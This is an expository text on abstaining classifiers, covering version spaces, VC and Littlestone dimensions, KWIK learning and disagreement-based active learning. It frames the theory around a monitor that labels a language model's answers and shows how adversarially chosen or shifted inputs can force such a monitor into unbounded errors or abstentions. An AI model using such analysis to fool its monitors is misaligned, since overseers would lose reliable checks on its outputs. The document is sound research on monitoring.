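# Abstention guarantees under deployment shift: worst-case inputs versus a fixed input distribution

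## Declining to answer when the surviving rules disagree

Classification with abstention is a branch of machine learning in which a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs, may decline to label an input. This is useful where a wrong label does much more harm than a missing one. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares it to the choice facing a family doctor who sees ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money, or risk a diagnosis that may be badly wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies of the subject.

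Learning theory has proofs that classifiers that can abstain will give few or no wrong answers without abstaining too often. Many of these proofs assume that the inputs a classifier meets in use come from the same source as its training data, so their guarantees may not hold if the inputs change after deployment. Other proofs assume nothing about where inputs come from, so their guarantees still hold after such a change, but they cover fewer kinds of problem.

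### From trusted labels to a version space

For example, a monitor might have to label a language model's answers true or false. Experts have checked forty of the answers. These answers are the *trusted inputs*, and the experts' verdicts are the *trusted labels*. After training, the monitor receives further answers, the *deployment inputs*, and must label each one or abstain.

More than one rule may fit all forty verdicts. One such rule labels an answer true when it is true, and another does so when the answer would persuade a competent reader. If the experts kept to questions that competent readers get right, the two rules agree on all forty answers, and further study of those verdicts will not distinguish them. The rules may well disagree on a proof too long for any reader to check.

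A *candidate rule*, or hypothesis, is a function from inputs to labels that the learner considers possible. The set of all candidate rules is the *class*. Labels are 0 or 1, which for the monitor mean false and true. The *version space* is the set of candidate rules that agree with every trusted label seen so far. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two rules in the version space disagree.

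The version space depends on the class of candidate rules as well as on the labels. Leaving the "persuades a competent reader" rule out of the class also removes the disagreement it would have caused, and accidentally leaving out the correct rule has the same effect. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the true labelling is one of the candidate rules. Since the trusted labels are correct, the true labelling is then consistent with all of them and is always in the version space.

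The *unanimity rule* answers only where all rules in the version space agree, and abstains elsewhere. In a realizable problem its answers are never wrong, because the true labelling is one of those rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener, who call it the consistent selective strategy, also prove that no other classifier can answer on more inputs and still be guaranteed never to err. To see why, suppose a classifier answers 1 on some input in the disagreement region. At least one surviving rule gives 0 there. If that rule were the true labelling, the trusted labels would be the same, so the classifier would still answer 1 and would be wrong.

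The classifier can apply the unanimity rule without listing the whole version space, which may be infinite. It adds the new input to the trusted set with label 0 and checks whether any candidate rule fits, then repeats the check with label 1 instead. If both checks find a fit, the input lies in the disagreement region and the classifier abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, each check tests whether such a boundary can separate the labelled points.

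Rules that fit the same sample can disagree on an input even when one of them is confident about it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) give an example in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. They trained a neural network on a random sample and treated outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. The positive inputs formed two separate regions, but the sample happened to contain no positive example from the right-hand one. The network's uncertain area lay only around the left-hand region, and after ten rounds of requesting more labels inside the uncertain area, the procedure had still not found the other region. Many other network configurations fitted the same sample and differed on the right, but the output of one network does not reveal this disagreement. A confidence score is therefore no substitute for the disagreement region, and the proof that unanimous answers are correct does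 not extend to confident ones.

### A threshold on the interval from 0 to 1

The standard small example is a threshold. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses it to introduce its model of abstention. Inputs and thresholds are numbers from 0 to 1. Each candidate rule has a threshold $t$ and labels an input $x$ with 1 if $x \ge t$ and with 0 otherwise. For the monitor, some procedure might turn each answer into a score, with answers above an unknown cut-off being true.

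Suppose the trusted inputs are 0.10 and 0.35, labelled 0, and 0.60 and 0.90, labelled 1. Any threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.60 fits them, so those thresholds make up the version space. Every surviving rule gives 0 on an input of 0.20 and 1 on an input of 0.70. On 0.50, the threshold 0.40 gives 1 while the threshold 0.55 gives 0. Some surviving rules disagree on every input strictly between 0.35 and 0.60, so that gap is the disagreement region. In general, the gap lies between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1, and the unanimity rule abstains inside it. The labels at 0.10 and 0.90 therefore don't affect where the rule abstains in this example.

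Thresholds are a very simple class, as measured by their *VC dimension* (for Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some rule in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds shatter a single input such as 0.50, since some thresholds lie below it and others above. They can't shatter a pair of inputs, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller input and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1.

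*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) computes the VC dimension of several other classes. If each rule labels one interval with 1 and everything outside it with 0, the VC dimension is 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two inputs but cannot contain the outer two of three inputs without the middle one. Unions of up to $s$ intervals have dimension $2s$. A finite class of $N$ rules has dimension at most $\log_2 N$, since shattering $k$ inputs takes $2^k$ different rules. A thousand rules can therefore shatter at most nine inputs. The disagreement region can also be described in terms of shattering, since an input lies in it exactly when the version space shatters that input on its own.

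### Wrong answers and abstentions

A guarantee for an abstaining classifier has to bound both its wrong answers and its *abstention rate*, the share of inputs on which it declines to answer. Either is trivial to bring to zero if the other does not matter, since a classifier can avoid all wrong answers by always abstaining, or all abstentions by always answering.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, require a learning algorithm to be both reliable and useful. It is reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" only on positive inputs and "No" only on negative ones. They note that an algorithm can meet this requirement without looking at any data, by producing a program that always answers "I don't know". To be useful, the algorithm must therefore produce a program that rarely gives that answer. They use the example of the American tax definition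 of a dependent. A learner need not know how to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening generations have all died, but if such a case occurs, it should answer "I don't know" rather than guess.

In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is 0.40 and deployment inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval. The unanimity rule abstains on the quarter of inputs between 0.35 and 0.60 and makes no errors. A classifier that always answers, with its threshold in the middle of that gap at 0.475, gives 0 instead of 1 on inputs from 0.40 up to 0.475, which is 7.5% of all inputs. In Balsubramani's account of the general trade-off, a classifier abstains on inputs whose labels are uncertain, and it would err relatively often on those inputs if it had to answer.

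Authors count errors differently, which can mislead readers. El-Yaniv and Wiener define *risk* as the error rate on the inputs the classifier answers, and *coverage* as the share it answers (one minus the abstention rate). Goel and colleagues count wrong answers over the whole run. A monitor that answers ten inputs out of a thousand and gets one wrong has a risk of 10%, but has made only one mistake in a thousand inputs. The two conventions agree when there are no wrong answers, which is one reason the zero-error case is easier to discuss.

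### Three claims about where inputs come from

The claim "the classifier abstains on at most 5% of inputs" is incomplete without the range of inputs it covers, which could be one particular source, any source that stays fixed, or any inputs at all.

A bound for one particular distribution is the weakest of these. The 25% abstention rate above is an example, since it depends on inputs falling evenly over the interval. If most inputs fell near 0 or 1, the same gap would cause far fewer abstentions. Many results in active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, also depend on the distribution, through a number called the disagreement coefficient.

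A bound that holds for every fixed distribution requires a stronger assumption. The distribution can be anything, and the learner need not know it, but the trusted inputs and all later inputs must be independent draws from it. Thresholds have a bound of this kind. Suppose we draw $n$ trusted inputs and one new input. The new input falls in the gap only if, among all $n+1$, it is the largest with true label 0 or the smallest with true label 1. Because the draws are independent and from the same distribution, the new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the chance that it is one of those two is at most $2/(n+1)$. This limits the abstention rate to 40% with four trusted inputs and 2% with 99. (Goel and colleagues state the chance as $1/n$, but their argument gives $2/(n+1)$, which is also what their total of $2 \log T$ abstentions over $T$ inputs requires.) The argument relies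 on a threshold having only two nearest neighbours among the inputs, and it does not work for every class.

The $2/(n+1)$ is an average over possible sets of trusted inputs. Other guarantees of this type use two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, instead. Rivest and Sloan's definition requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the program says "I don't know" on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The $\delta$ bounds the chance of an unlucky set of training examples. Blumer and colleagues showed that learners that always answer can have a guarantee of this form on their error rate, with one sample size for all distributions, exactly when the VC dimension of the class is finite. One of their examples is learning "medium build", defined by a range of heights and a range of weights. The learner outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, and $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$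 examples suffice. For an error of at most 10% with 95% probability, 176 people are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. Bounds for one distribution and bounds for every fixed distribution are both *distributional guarantees*.

A *worst-case input guarantee* holds for every sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary chooses with full knowledge of the classifier's past answers. It assumes no input distribution, so the bound must be a count rather than a probability over inputs. Mistake-bound learning gives this kind of guarantee by bounding the errors of a learner that must always answer, and KWIK learning does so by bounding the abstentions of a learner whose answers must be accurate. For thresholds, the unanimity rule gives no wrong answers on any sequence, but its number of abstentions is unbounded because an adversary can place every input inside the gap.

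So a single classifier can have two guarantees of different strengths. In Rivest and Sloan's definition, reliability must hold for every input, while usefulness is a probability under the distribution that supplied the training examples. A claim that a method "works for all distributions" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these two properties it covers.

### What changes under deployment shift

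*Deployment shift* means here that the inputs change but each input's correct label does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, the monitor's trusted inputs might be short answers to school-level questions, and its deployment inputs long technical arguments. The shift makes long technical arguments more common but does not change which of them are valid. In contrast, an answer that names the current holder of an office can be true one year and false the next. Unless the date is part of the input, the correct label has changed, and trusted labels from last year may be wrong.

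Under this definition, the new inputs may be independent draws from a second distribution, or an adversary may pick them one at a time. The adversary that Goel and colleagues study fits the definition closely because it can insert any input into the stream, but the true rule still determines that input's label.

In the threshold example, if the true threshold stays at 0.40 and the four trusted labels stay the same, but all deployment inputs now fall evenly between 0.35 and 0.50, the error rate of the classifier with its threshold at 0.475 rises from 7.5% to 50%. The unanimity rule still gives no wrong answers, but it abstains on every input.

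This is consistent with the bound of $2/(n+1)$, which holds for every fixed distribution, but only when the trusted inputs and the deployment inputs both come from that distribution. If the trusted inputs had also come from between 0.35 and 0.50, the bound would have applied there, because the gap would have narrowed within that range as labels accumulated.

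## Guarantees for every sequence of inputs: mistake bounds and KWIK

Worst-case input guarantees still hold after the source of the inputs changes, but unlike the examples so far, they require a supply of correct labels during deployment. The learner receives inputs one at a time, responds to each, and then gets feedback that it can use on later inputs. For the monitor, experts must keep checking some of the language model's answers during deployment. Trusted labels from before deployment shrink the version space before the sequence begins.

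### Mistake-bound learning and the halving algorithm

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that must answer every time. In each trial the learner receives an input, predicts 0 or 1, and then finds out whether the prediction was correct. One fixed rule from a given class determines every correct label (the realizable setting), but an adversary may choose the inputs and their order. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the number of wrong predictions that holds for every rule in the class and every sequence of inputs.

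If the class is finite, the *halving algorithm* keeps the version space and predicts the label that most of the rules in it give. When the prediction is wrong, every rule that gave that label leaves the version space, so at most half of the rules remain. Starting from $N$ rules, at most $N/2^m$ remain after $m$ mistakes. The true rule always remains, so $N/2^m \ge 1$ and therefore $m \le \log_2 N$. With a thousand rules, the algorithm makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence is.

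The bound does not restrict when the mistakes occur. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one input as often as it likes before turning to inputs whose answers the learner does not yet know. A monitor that has answered ten thousand similar inputs without a mistake could therefore still make all nine mistakes in a row if the inputs shift during deployment.

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

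The number of rules is only a rough guide to the number of mistakes. The exact number depends on how many mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary presents an input on which the surviving rules disagree, waits for the prediction, and announces the opposite label. It can repeat this as long as the surviving rules still disagree on some input, so it should choose inputs that leave plenty of disagreement whichever label it announces.

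A *mistake tree* is a plan for the adversary. The first input is at the root. Each input has two branches, one for each label, and each branch leads to the input the adversary presents next if it has announced that label. For every path from top to bottom, at least one rule in the class must give all the labels along it. If every path contains $k$ inputs, the adversary can force $k$ mistakes on any deterministic learner. The *Littlestone dimension* of the class is the largest $k$ for which such a tree exists.

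Littlestone also showed that a learner can always limit its mistakes to this number. Like halving, his *standard optimal algorithm* splits the surviving rules by whether they give 0 or 1 on the new input, but it predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Suppose the version space has dimension $k$. The two groups cannot both have dimension $k$, because the adversary could then join their two trees under the new input to make a tree of depth $k+1$. A mistake leaves the learner with the other group, whose dimension is at most $k-1$, so each mistake reduces the dimension by at least one.

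Littlestone gives an example with nine rules in which halving can make more mistakes than the optimal algorithm. On one input, five rules give 0 and four give 1. Each of the five gives 1 on only one input, which is different for each rule, so an algorithm can tell them apart with at most one further mistake. The other four give every combination of labels on two further inputs, so they can lead to two further mistakes. Halving predicts 0, the majority label, and if that is wrong it can make three mistakes in total. The optimal algorithm predicts 1, and if that is wrong only the five rules remain, so it makes at most two.

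If the class shatters a set of inputs, the adversary can build a mistake tree by presenting those inputs in a fixed order, whatever labels it announces. The Littlestone dimension is therefore at least as large as the VC dimension. It can be much larger, because in most mistake trees the next input depends on the label just announced.

Both algorithms must track every surviving rule, which is impractical for large classes. Littlestone's main result is an efficient algorithm, Winnow, for one such class. Each input is a list of $n$ attributes that are present or absent, and the label is 1 if at least one of $k$ relevant attributes is present. Winnow gives every attribute a weight and predicts 1 when the weights of the attributes present add up to more than a fixed threshold. After wrongly predicting 0, it doubles the weights of the attributes present, and after wrongly predicting 1, it sets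 those weights to zero. It makes at most $2k\log_2 n + 2$ mistakes, so at most 61 when three of 1,000 attributes are relevant.

### KWIK learning and its origin in reinforcement learning

Mistake-bound learning limits the number of wrong answers but doesn't require the learner to indicate which answers may be wrong. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008; longer journal version, 2011) proposed the KWIK model, in which the learner must abstain on every input it might get wrong. This requirement resembles Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning, but KWIK's limit on abstentions must hold for every sequence of inputs, whereas Rivest and Sloan assumed a fixed input distribution.

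Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the results, motivated the KWIK framework. The program's actions affect what it sees next, and those actions change as it learns, so its inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. A guarantee that assumes such draws does not apply.

Li and colleagues give an example in which a program repeatedly crosses a small network and must find the lowest-cost of three paths. Three known numbers describe each edge, and the edge's cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which makes the top path cost 12, the middle one 13 and the bottom one 14. Suppose the program starts with the middle path and observes edges described by (1, 1, 1), which cost 3 each, and one edge described by (1, 0, 0), which costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these observations. With those weights,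 the program estimates a cost of 13 for the middle path and 14 for each of the others, so it always takes the middle path and never observes an edge that would correct its estimates.

A program that separates known costs from unknown ones avoids this trap. The bottom path has an edge described by (0, 1, 1). That is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so the edge costs 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the program can calculate that the bottom path costs 14. The top path has edges described by (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed edges can produce. Their cost is unknown, so the program tries that path next and finds it is the cheapest. With $d$ weights, the program takes a path that isn't the cheapest at most $d$ times, because each such trip reveals the cost of at least one edge that it couldn't have calculated before.

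An earlier algorithm, Rmax, worked similarly. It estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, records which estimates rest on enough observations, and encourages the program to try actions whose outcomes are still uncertain. Li and colleagues identified what such algorithms need from their learning component. According to *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), a program that learns a model of its environment is efficient if its model learner is an efficient KWIK learner. The paper also treats cases where the true model is outside the class.

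The formal protocol has two parameters, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks the true rule from the class and then the inputs, and may choose both adversarially. On each input the learner either answers or abstains, and it sees the correct label, or a noisy observation of it, only after abstaining. A run fails if any answer is more than $\varepsilon$ from the correct value, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The number of abstentions in a run must stay below a fixed bound, ideally polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe the class.

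Both parameters matter when the learner has to estimate a probability. To learn how often a biased coin comes up heads, it can abstain on the first $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ tosses and answer with the observed frequency after that. To get within 0.1 of the true value with 95% probability, the learner abstains 185 times. When the labels are 0 or 1 and free of noise, an answer is either right or wrong, and a learner can satisfy the definition without ever failing.

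The *enumeration algorithm* does this for any finite class. It applies the unanimity rule and uses the label it receives after each abstention to update the version space. It abstains only when surviving rules disagree, so each of these labels removes at least one rule. The true rule always remains, so a class of $N$ rules causes at most $N-1$ abstentions. The learner does not need labels after its answers, because all surviving rules gave the same correct answer and the label would remove none of them. Without labels after abstentions, however, an adversary could present the same disputed input forever, and the learner would abstain every time.

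Enumeration can lead to far fewer abstentions than memorising the outcome for each input. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict from who is present whether there will be a fight. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, and an owner who memorised the outcome for each might have to abstain on nearly all of them. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times.

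Some infinite classes also have small KWIK bounds. In another of their examples, the correct output is either the distance from the input to an unknown point on a line, or an unknown straight-line function of the input. The learner abstains on the inputs 2 and 8 and sees the outputs 2 and 4. The only rules that fit are the distance from the point 4 and the function $(x+4)/3$. On the input 1 they give 3 and 5/3, so the learner abstains a third time and sees the output 3, which leaves only the distance rule. This works because a numerical output can rule out nearly all of an infinite class, whereas a label of 0 or 1 often rules out very little.

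### One positive input among 1,024

Balsubramani shows that any KWIK learner for 0/1 labels can become a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by guessing wherever it would have abstained. The mistake-bound model then reveals whether the guess was right, which gives the learner the label it needs to continue. If it would have abstained at most $B$ times, it makes at most $B$ mistakes.

The reverse is far from true. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 possible inputs is positive, so the class has 1,024 rules, one for each possible positive input. A learner that must always answer can say 0 until the positive input arrives. It makes only that one mistake, because it then knows the rule.

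A learner that must never be wrong can't do this. It has to abstain on each new input, because that input could be the positive one. If the adversary leaves the positive input until last, each label of 0 removes just one rule, and the learner abstains 1,023 times before it can identify the correct rule. Allowing it to fail in 5% of runs saves only about 51 of these abstentions, by letting it answer 0 on a random 5% of the inputs.

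*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses this class to show how a problem that is easy in the mistake-bound model can be hard in KWIK. A learner that always answers does well to predict 0 by default, because 0 is nearly always right and the one exception reveals the rule. A KWIK learner can't use this default, because it must be certain of an answer before giving it, and 0 is only very probably right.

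### Thresholds on a grid and on the continuum

Thresholds are also hard for learners that always answer. On a grid of 1,023 points, each threshold rule labels every point from some position onwards with 1. The threshold can be at any of the points or beyond the last one, so there are 1,024 rules. The adversary presents the middle point and announces that the learner's prediction was wrong, which leaves 512 rules. Repeating this with the middle of the remaining range leaves 256. The adversary can force ten mistakes this way, and the halving algorithm never makes more than ten, so the Littlestone dimension is exactly 10. Littlestone used the same construction to show that a class of VC dimension 1 can have any mistake bound, however large.

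To force abstentions instead of mistakes, the adversary starts at the left end of the grid and moves right one point at a time, labelling every point 0. At each step the threshold could be at that point or further right, so a learner that is not allowed to be wrong has to abstain. Each label then removes only one rule, so the learner abstains 1,023 times. On a grid of $N$ points, the adversary can force about $\log_2 N$ mistakes or $N$ abstentions.

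If the inputs can be any number from 0 to 1, the numbers of mistakes and abstentions are both unbounded. Suppose trusted labels have narrowed the threshold to somewhere between 0.35 and 0.60. The adversary can present the midpoint, 0.475, give it the opposite label to the one the learner predicts, and then do the same with the midpoint of the remaining gap. The gap never closes and some threshold always fits the labels, so a learner that always answers can be wrong on every input. A learner that abstains instead of guessing abstains on every input. Yet the VC dimension is 1, and the same problem is easy when all inputs come from one fixed distribution.

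Rounding the inputs makes both bounds finite again. If the monitor rounds its scores to six decimal places, it makes at most 19 mistakes when it always answers, but it may have to abstain about a million times if it must never be wrong.

The table compares four classes. The first three have 1,024 rules each.

| Class | VC dimension | Most mistakes if the learner must always answer | Most abstentions if it must never be wrong |
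|---|---|---|---|
| One positive input among 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Thresholds on a grid of 1,023 points | 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
| All possible labellings of 10 inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 | 1 | unbounded | unbounded |

In the class of all labellings, a learner never needs to abstain twice on the same input, so ten abstentions are enough. Neither the number of rules nor the VC dimension determines the number of abstentions.

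Li and colleagues left open what determines the worst-case number of abstentions. For 0/1 labels without noise, it is the *eluder dimension* of the class, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs, labelled by one rule in the class, in which rules consistent with the earlier labels still disagree on each new input. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) relates this dimension to two patterns that a class may contain. One is a set of thresholds, and the other is a star, a set of inputs where, for each input, some rule differs from a shared base rule on that input and no other in the set, as in the example with a single positive input. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a proof that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when both patterns are limited in size. The thresholds are limited exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, so a class with a finite mistake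 bound also has a finite limit on abstentions unless it contains arbitrarily large stars.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Abstaining 1,023 times to avoid one mistake will often not be worthwhile. Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner up to $k$ mistakes and ask how few abstentions it needs. When $k=0$, the requirement is the same as in KWIK. Once $k$ reaches the halving bound, the learner never needs to abstain.

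In their model, the learner sees the correct label after every response, whether it answered or abstained. A KWIK learner doesn't need labels after it answers, because its answers are always correct. A learner allowed a limited number of mistakes has to know when it makes one, so the monitor's experts would have to check its answers as well as its abstentions.

Their algorithm takes a vote among the surviving rules. It answers with the majority if the minority is small, and otherwise abstains. For a class of 1,000 rules and one allowed mistake, the cut-off for the minority is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6. Each abstention removes at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 31 abstentions before the mistake. If the majority is wrong, at most 31 rules are left, and the learner switches to the enumeration algorithm, which abstains at most 30 more times. The total is at most 61 abstentions. The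 paper's general formula for one mistake, $2\sqrt{N}$, gives a slightly looser bound of 63. With no mistakes allowed, the bound is 999.

For $k$ mistakes, the first cut-off is $N^{k/(k+1)}$, and the algorithm recalculates it after each mistake from the number of rules left and the mistakes still allowed. It abstains at most $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ times. With 1,000 rules and two mistakes, the first cut-off is 100, so the algorithm abstains at most 10 times before the first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 100 rules, and by the formula for one mistake there are then at most $2\sqrt{100}=20$ more abstentions, for a total of at most 30. Allowing one mistake instead of none lowers the bound by over 900 abstentions, but allowing a second lowers it by only about 30 more.

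Sayedi and colleagues link this to a well-known puzzle, in which you have two eggs and must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you would have to go up floor by floor, because a break ends the search. A second egg lets you take larger steps until the first one breaks, then search the last step floor by floor. In a building of 1,000 floors, you drop the first egg from floor 45, then from 44 floors higher, then 43, and so on. Each step is one floor shorter to make up for the drop you have just used, so you never need more than 45 drops. In the learning problem, a mistake is like a broken egg, and an abstention is like a drop that the egg survives. By shrinking its cut-off in the same way, the learner reduces its abstentions from $2\sqrt{N}$ to about $\sqrt{2N}$, which is about 45 for 1,000 rules.

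The general algorithm has to count the surviving rules, which is impractical if there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast alternative for Winnow's class, where the label is 1 if any relevant attribute is present. The learner sorts the attributes into relevant, irrelevant and undecided. It answers 1 if the input has an attribute known to be relevant, and 0 if all the input's attributes are known to be irrelevant. Otherwise, if exactly one of the input's attributes is undecided, the learner abstains, and the label then shows whether that attribute is relevant. If two or more are undecided, it answers 1, and if that is wrong, all of them must be irrelevant. Each abstention therefore settles one attribute and each mistake settles at least two, so with $n$ attributes and $M$ mistakes, there are at most $n-2M$ abstentions.

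With 20 attributes, this learner makes at most 10 mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 20. A learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can be forced to abstain 184,756 times, once for every combination of 10 attributes out of 20. The adversary presents these combinations one at a time and labels each of them 1. When a new combination arrives, the relevant attributes could still be exactly the ten it leaves out. Every earlier combination contains at least one of those ten, so this would fit all the earlier labels but make the new label 0.

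Sayedi and colleagues also treat linear classifiers, an infinite class, by measuring the volume of the set of surviving rules instead of counting them. This requires assuming that every input lies at least some distance, the *margin*, from the true boundary. For thresholds between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 means that any threshold within 0.01 of the true one labels every input correctly. The surviving thresholds therefore always cover a range at least 0.02 wide, unless the true threshold is within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Each input within this range splits it in two, and a learner that predicts the label given by thresholds in the longer part at least halves the range with each mistake, so it makes at most five mistakes.

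The margin also limits how often a learner abstains when it is not allowed to make mistakes, if it knows the size of the margin. If an input of 0.30 has label 0, the true threshold must be at least 0.31, and any input with label 1 must be at least 0.32. The learner can therefore answer 0 on everything below 0.32. The same reasoning applies downwards from an input labelled 1, so each abstention narrows the range of uncertain inputs by at least 0.02, and about 50 abstentions are enough. Sayedi and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers in general, but it covers only learners that are allowed at least one mistake. All these guarantees are weaker than the ones for finite classes because they assume that inputs respect the margin, and deployment shift could bring inputs that don't.

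### The extended Littlestone dimension

These algorithms give upper limits on the number of abstentions, but a particular class might need far fewer. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact number for any class and any budget of mistakes when the learner is deterministic. They count mistakes and abstentions together.

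Their method extends the mistake tree so that the adversary's plan also specifies which label to announce if the learner abstains. If the learner answers, the adversary announces the opposite label, as before, which uses up one of the learner's $k$ allowed mistakes. The *extended Littlestone dimension* for budget $k$ is the largest $m$ for which some plan forces every learner that makes at most $k$ mistakes to make at least $m$ mistakes and abstentions in total. When $k$ equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are equal.

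The matching algorithm answers wherever the surviving rules agree. On a disputed input, it computes how many further mistakes and abstentions the adversary could force after each possible response (0, 1 or abstaining) and picks the response with the lowest number. Once it has made all the mistakes it is allowed, it abstains on every disputed input.

For a finite class of $N$ rules, the extended dimension is at most the largest $t$ for which

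$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le N.$$

This formula comes from counting the rules that the adversary's plan needs. Each input in the plan has two branches. The adversary follows one after an abstention, and the learner can reach the other only by making a mistake, which counts as a departure. A plan that forces $t$ rounds must continue for $t$ rounds along every path with at most $k$ departures. Exactly $i$ departures occur on $\binom{t}{i}$ of these paths. One further departure can come at any point along them, which adds another $\binom{t}{k+1}$ paths. Each path needs its own rule to match its labels, so the class must contain at least as many rules as the sum.

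Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this limit is exact for thresholds. A class of 1,000 thresholds can force 999 mistakes and abstentions when the learner may make no mistakes, 44 when it may make one, and 18 when it may make two. No class of 1,000 rules can force more. Balsubramani had suggested a year earlier that a fuller analysis of the egg puzzle would tighten the bound of Sayedi and colleagues, and for two mistakes the new limit is well below their 30.

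Infinite classes do not always allow such a gradual exchange of mistakes for abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri consider the class in which at most $l$ inputs out of infinitely many are exceptions to a single default label. Its Littlestone dimension is $l$. A learner that always gives the default label never abstains and makes at most $l$ mistakes, one for each exception, but with any smaller mistake budget the number of abstentions is unbounded. The adversary keeps presenting new inputs, announcing the opposite label whenever the learner answers and the default label whenever it abstains. Once the learner has used up its budget, there may still be an exception left, so it has to abstain on every new input from then on.

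This result depends on the adversary choosing every input. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies the same tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions when the adversary chooses only some of the inputs.

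## Guarantees for a fixed input distribution: disagreement-based active learning

An adversary can make the unanimity rule abstain on thresholds forever by placing every input inside the gap. Independent draws from a fixed distribution don't depend on where the gap is, so they land in it less often as it narrows. Most results on how quickly these abstentions become rare come from active learning, where researchers studied how many labels a learner has to request.

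### The CAL algorithm

Active learning suits problems in which inputs are easy to collect but labels are not. The monitor's designers can collect as many of the language model's answers as they like, but every expert verdict takes time. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's 1994 algorithm, which later authors call CAL after their initials, reduces the number of labels needed by requesting only those it cannot deduce from the labels it already has.

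CAL begins with the whole class as its version space and goes through randomly drawn inputs one at a time. It requests an input's label only if surviving rules disagree on it, and then discards every rule that gives the other label. Once it has used up its label budget, it returns any surviving rule as its classifier, which never abstains.

Suppose the true threshold is 0.40 and the labels so far leave a gap from 0.35 to 0.60. The next input is 0.20, where every surviving threshold gives 0, so CAL skips it. For the following input, 0.50, CAL requests a label and receives a 1, which moves the upper end of the gap down to 0.50. When 0.55 arrives, CAL skips it, although it would have requested its label before seeing the label for 0.50.

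CAL loses no information by skipping an input, because in a realizable problem a label that all remaining rules agree on is correct, and requesting it would not remove any rule. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, notes that after $m$ inputs CAL has the same version space as a learner that received all $m$ labels. This is true for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. CAL is in effect the enumeration algorithm from the KWIK model, with a label request wherever that algorithm would abstain. The fixed distribution affects only how often CAL requests a label.

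### The disagreement coefficient

The usual way to bound CAL's requests goes through the *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007. Let $P$ be the input distribution and $f^*$ the true rule. The distance between two rules is the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from $P$, so a rule's distance from $f^*$ is its error rate. Let $B(r)$ be the set of rules in the class within distance $r$ of $f^*$, and $\mathrm{DIS}(B(r))$ the set of inputs on which some of those rules disagree. The coefficient is

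$$\theta(r_0)=\max\left\{1,\ \sup_{r>r_0}\frac{P(\mathrm{DIS}(B(r)))}{r}\right\},$$

where "sup" means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. Each rule in $B(r)$ is wrong on at most a share $r$ of inputs, but different rules may be wrong in different places, and the disagreement region contains all of those places. The coefficient measures how much larger this region can be than the errors of a single rule.

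A threshold within distance $r$ of the true one can lie on either side of it, with at most a share $r$ of the inputs between them. The disagreement region therefore has probability at most $2r$, so the disagreement coefficient is at most 2 under any distribution.

The bound on CAL's requests takes three steps, and all three use the fixed distribution. It starts from a classical result, which Blumer and colleagues gave in a sharpened form. After $m$ random inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every surviving rule has an error rate of at most

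$$r_m=\frac{2}{m}\left(d\log_2\frac{2em}{d}+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. Here the $m$ inputs must be independent draws from $P$, and $P$ must also be the distribution that defines the error rate. A rule that is often wrong on inputs from $P$ would probably have been wrong on one of the $m$ inputs, and CAL would have discarded it.

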